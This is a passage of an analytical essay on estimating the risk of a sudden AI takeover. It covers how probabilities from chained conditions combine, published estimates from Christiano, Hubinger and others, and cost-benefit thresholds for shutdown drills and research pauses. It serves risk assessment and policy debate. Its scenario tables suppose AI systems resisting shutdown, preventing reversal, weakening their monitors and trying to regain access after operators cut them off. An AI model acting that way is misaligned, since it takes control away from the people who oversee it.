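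Yudkowsky calls a related error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate, even if it adds nothing new. Carlsmith knew about this problem, so he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

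The superforecasters' answers show a similar gap. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole question was 1%. The product of the medians doesn't have to equal the overall median, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, a judge whose chained estimate and direct guess differ fivefold should find out why before trusting either.

### When the conditions share a cause

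Suppose each of the five conditions has a 30% chance of holding. If they are independent, all five hold together 0.24% of the time.

Now suppose that one cause affects them all, as it could with Steckler's obstacles. There is a 20% chance that the world is a dangerous one, in which each condition has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise each has a probability of 0.15. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But the chance that all five hold is now

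0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.118

or about 12%, nearly 50 times as high.

| Condition | Chance if independent | Chance with a shared cause, if the earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability outruns safeguards | 30% | 30% |
| Systems turn together without useful warning | 30% | 60% |
| People cannot switch them off | 30% | 83% |
| Systems can prevent reversal | 30% | 89% |
| Institutions are too slow | 30% | 90% |
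| All five | 0.24% | 12% |

The percentages in the last column rise because each condition that holds is evidence of being in the dangerous world. Once two conditions hold, the judge should be 90% sure of being in that world. Almost all of the 12% therefore comes from the 20% chance that the world is dangerous. If that chance were 5%, with the other inputs unchanged, the total would be about 3%. A judge with limited time should spend most of it investigating what could make all the conditions true together.

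A rapid acceleration in AI research is the most obvious thing that could link the conditions. It would leave less time to build safeguards, make the systems better able to resist a shutdown, and leave institutions too slow to respond even if they worked as fast as they do now. Competition could also link the conditions, if companies in a race cut back on testing and then hesitate to switch off a product while their rivals keep selling theirs. Dependence could too, because a society that needs AI for its monitoring, hospitals and army is more likely to meet several of the conditions at once.

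Scepticism about AI also affects the estimate through a shared cause. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that today's language models lead to general intelligence. Someone who agreed with him would lower their estimate of the chance of the dangerous world, and with it their estimates for all five conditions.

Some links between the conditions reduce the risk. If capability outran safeguards in public, the resulting incidents might frighten governments into preparing. If that cut the chance of slow institutions from 30% to 10%, the combined probability would fall from 0.24% to 0.08%, assuming the conditions are otherwise independent. Carlsmith expects corrections of this kind, including product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, but worries that very fast progress in AI would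 leave no time for such corrections.

### Adding other routes

A chain of conditions gives the probability of one route to losing control, so other routes raise the total. An accident that did irreversible damage could cause a sudden, lasting loss of control even if no system sought power. If the takeover route has a 12% chance and an independent accidental route has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is about 15%.

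It is easy to overstate the risk by combining many routes to takeover. Somebody who lists ten ways for AI to take over, gives each a 5% chance and treats them as independent will get a total of about 40%. But if all ten need the same overwhelming capability, and any system that had it would probably succeed by several of them, the true total could be barely more than 5%. Long chains of required conditions understate risk for the same reason, because people overlook what the conditions have in common.

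### What the published estimates measure

Christiano alone gave several figures in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his September estimates of a catastrophic loss of control. In his first Hinton Lecture, on 9 November, he described an AI takeover in which anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A week later he gave more figures in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

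Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave his figure in September. Globaia reproduces the results of a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Source | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None reported | 4% |
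| Same | Same | Three years | None reported | 15% |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | Not stated | Developers build AI in the fastest, easiest way | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Same | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly over 10% |
| Same | Superintelligence exists | One year | Developers don't slow down | About one in three |
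| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | None reported | Over 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None reported | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | Same | By 2100 | None reported | 3% |

Christiano and Hubinger both gave a figure of 10%, but Christiano's covers the next year and Hubinger's covers a decade. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year, a tenth of Christiano's. Christiano was also describing a takeover, which some or all people might survive.

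Globaia converts the tournament figures in the same way, to about one in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and one in 2,500 for the experts. It compares them with a limit of one in 10,000 a year for the failure of an existing dam. But forecasters don't expect the risk to be the same every year. Gaydio reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but worries about a superintelligence that AI helps to build. The tournament forecasts are also old, since participants last changed them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

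Other well-known estimates are vaguer. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters in which people keep control of AI and use it to harm each other.

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Christiano would accept part of this, since he says that no quantitative model or set of similar past events supports a number, so any figure is somebody's opinion. But the objection applies just as much to a figure close to zero.

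Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate of takeover risk can reflect enormous uncertainty. For example, someone might see a one-in-five chance of a world in which takeover is as likely as not, and hardly any risk otherwise. That person could reasonably change their estimate to 30% or 2% within months.

Christiano's estimates have changed a lot. In an older interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Infobae reports that in the two months before his lectures, he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he called low-confidence. He was impressed by AI systems' burst of results in mathematics in October and by their progress on a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The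 share of these jobs that AI systems did acceptably rose from less than 2% to about 40% in the year to November.

He also cited METR researchers who spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress. Zvi replies that one would have expected this result from the public trends. If so, the finding should make a judge more confident in the existing estimate without raising it much.

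### Whether anyone has estimated suddenness

None of these figures separates sudden loss of control from gradual loss, since extinction can follow a slow loss of control and a takeover can follow years of warnings. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, but he now sees a meaningful risk of losing control very soon.

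*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". In one scenario, a single hostile system "quickly" becomes able to dominate the world. This scenario and the two from Christiano's *What failure looks like* together received about half of the probability. War and misuse together received 26%, and "other" received 25%.

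The wording combines speed, hostility and a single system, so respondents had no separate option for a fast takeover by many systems. *What failure looks like* itself includes a sudden breakdown. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios overlap and advise readers to treat the results with caution.

Surveys about takeoff speed don't cover whether people would keep control of AI. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every task within two years of first outperforming them at all tasks. That estimate is old, and it covers only how fast capability might rise. Safeguards might keep up with that rise or fail long before it.

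The chance of a sudden takeover is the chance of any takeover multiplied by the share of takeovers that would be sudden. If the chance of a takeover is 10% and between half and nine-tenths of takeovers would be sudden, the result is 5% to 9%. Christiano's one-year figure helps a little in estimating that share. People regained control in all the known incidents of 2026, so recoverability seems to be high now, and it would have to collapse within a year for a takeover to happen in that time. Such a takeover would be sudden for any institution that needs more than a year to respond, such as a parliament passing a new law. A forecast of takeover by 2100 doesn't indicate how quickly the takeover would happen.

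### Choosing precautions without agreeing on a number

People who disagree about all of this can still agree on some precautions, because several would help whether the loss was sudden or gradual.

| Precaution | If the loss would be sudden | If it would be gradual | Cost if no loss was coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown drills on working systems | Expose off switches that would fail | Show whether recovery is slowing from year to year | Interrupted services |
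| Monitors and suppliers that don't share components | Keep one flaw from disabling everything | Keep alternatives available | Duplicate spending |
| Reserves, and staff who can work without AI | Make an emergency shutdown bearable | Slow the growth of dependence | Lower efficiency |
| Pausing the most advanced research | Gives safeguards time to catch up | Helps little if existing AI is enough to displace people | Later medicines and defences |
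| Limiting the decisions people hand to AI | Comes too late if the loss is months away | Addresses the main cause | Lost business to rivals without limits |

The hardest choice is whether to pause. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to immediately stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft during a later pause. He thinks reaching that level of security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. He says unsophisticated intruders recently got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. He admits that few people share his view.

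His argument depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress stayed at its ordinary pace, companies could probably improve their security while continuing their research. But if the dangerous period could begin within a year, a year spent on security might use up all the time available.

One argument against a pause is that people need much smarter models to defend against other AI. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), calls this the best argument for training such models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. A mistaken pause would therefore harm safety as well as business, particularly if some developers ignored it.

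The earlier rule for alarms, which compares the cost *C* with the loss *L*, also works for precautions. If a precaution removes a fraction *e* of the risk, it pays for itself on average when the probability of the loss exceeds C/(eL). The costs and effects in this table are invented. The larger loss, $16 trillion, is roughly the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers's 2020 estimate of what Covid-19 would cost the United States.

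| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above, for a $1 trillion loss | Worthwhile above, for a $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National shutdown drills | $50 million | 5% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Six-month pause | $200 billion | 50% | 40% | 2.5% |

At a 1% chance of losing control, the drills would be worthwhile against either loss, but the pause would not be. At 10%, the pause would be worthwhile only against the larger loss. Counting deaths or the permanence of a takeover would lower the thresholds, while doubts about whether a pause would halve the risk would raise them.

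### Observations that should move the estimate

Some observations should change the overall chance of losing control, and others mainly the share of that chance that belongs to a sudden loss.

| Observation | Chance of losing control | Share that is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up machine-learning research as much as it sped up mathematics in October 2026 | Up | Up |
| No such acceleration appears by the end of 2027 | Down | Down |
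| Unannounced shutdown drills keep working on the most capable models | Down | Down |
| Developers' response times shrink faster than the time agents need to gain administrator control | Down | Down |
| More agents weaken the systems that monitor them | Up | Up |
| Agents openly try to regain access after their operators cut them off, and fail | Up | Down, because people would have had a warning |
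| Somebody steals the weights of a leading model | Up | Up, since slowing down becomes harder |
| Hospitals and utilities can no longer work by hand | Up | Unclear, since the decline is slow but a faulty update could end it abruptly |
| Companies report no incidents for a year while models' reasoning gets harder to read | Little change | Little change |

The comparison with mathematics comes from Christiano's second lecture. BetaKit reports that he considers machine learning similar to mathematics but messier and more limited by computing power, although it attracts far more investment. If he is right about the similarity, this test could produce a result sooner than most of the others.

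Several of these observations, like the incidents of 2026, could share a cause. For example, a rapid acceleration in research might weaken monitoring and make theft more tempting within the same few months. Judges should also write down beforehand how much each observation would change their estimate, so that they cannot interpret it afterwards to suit their view.
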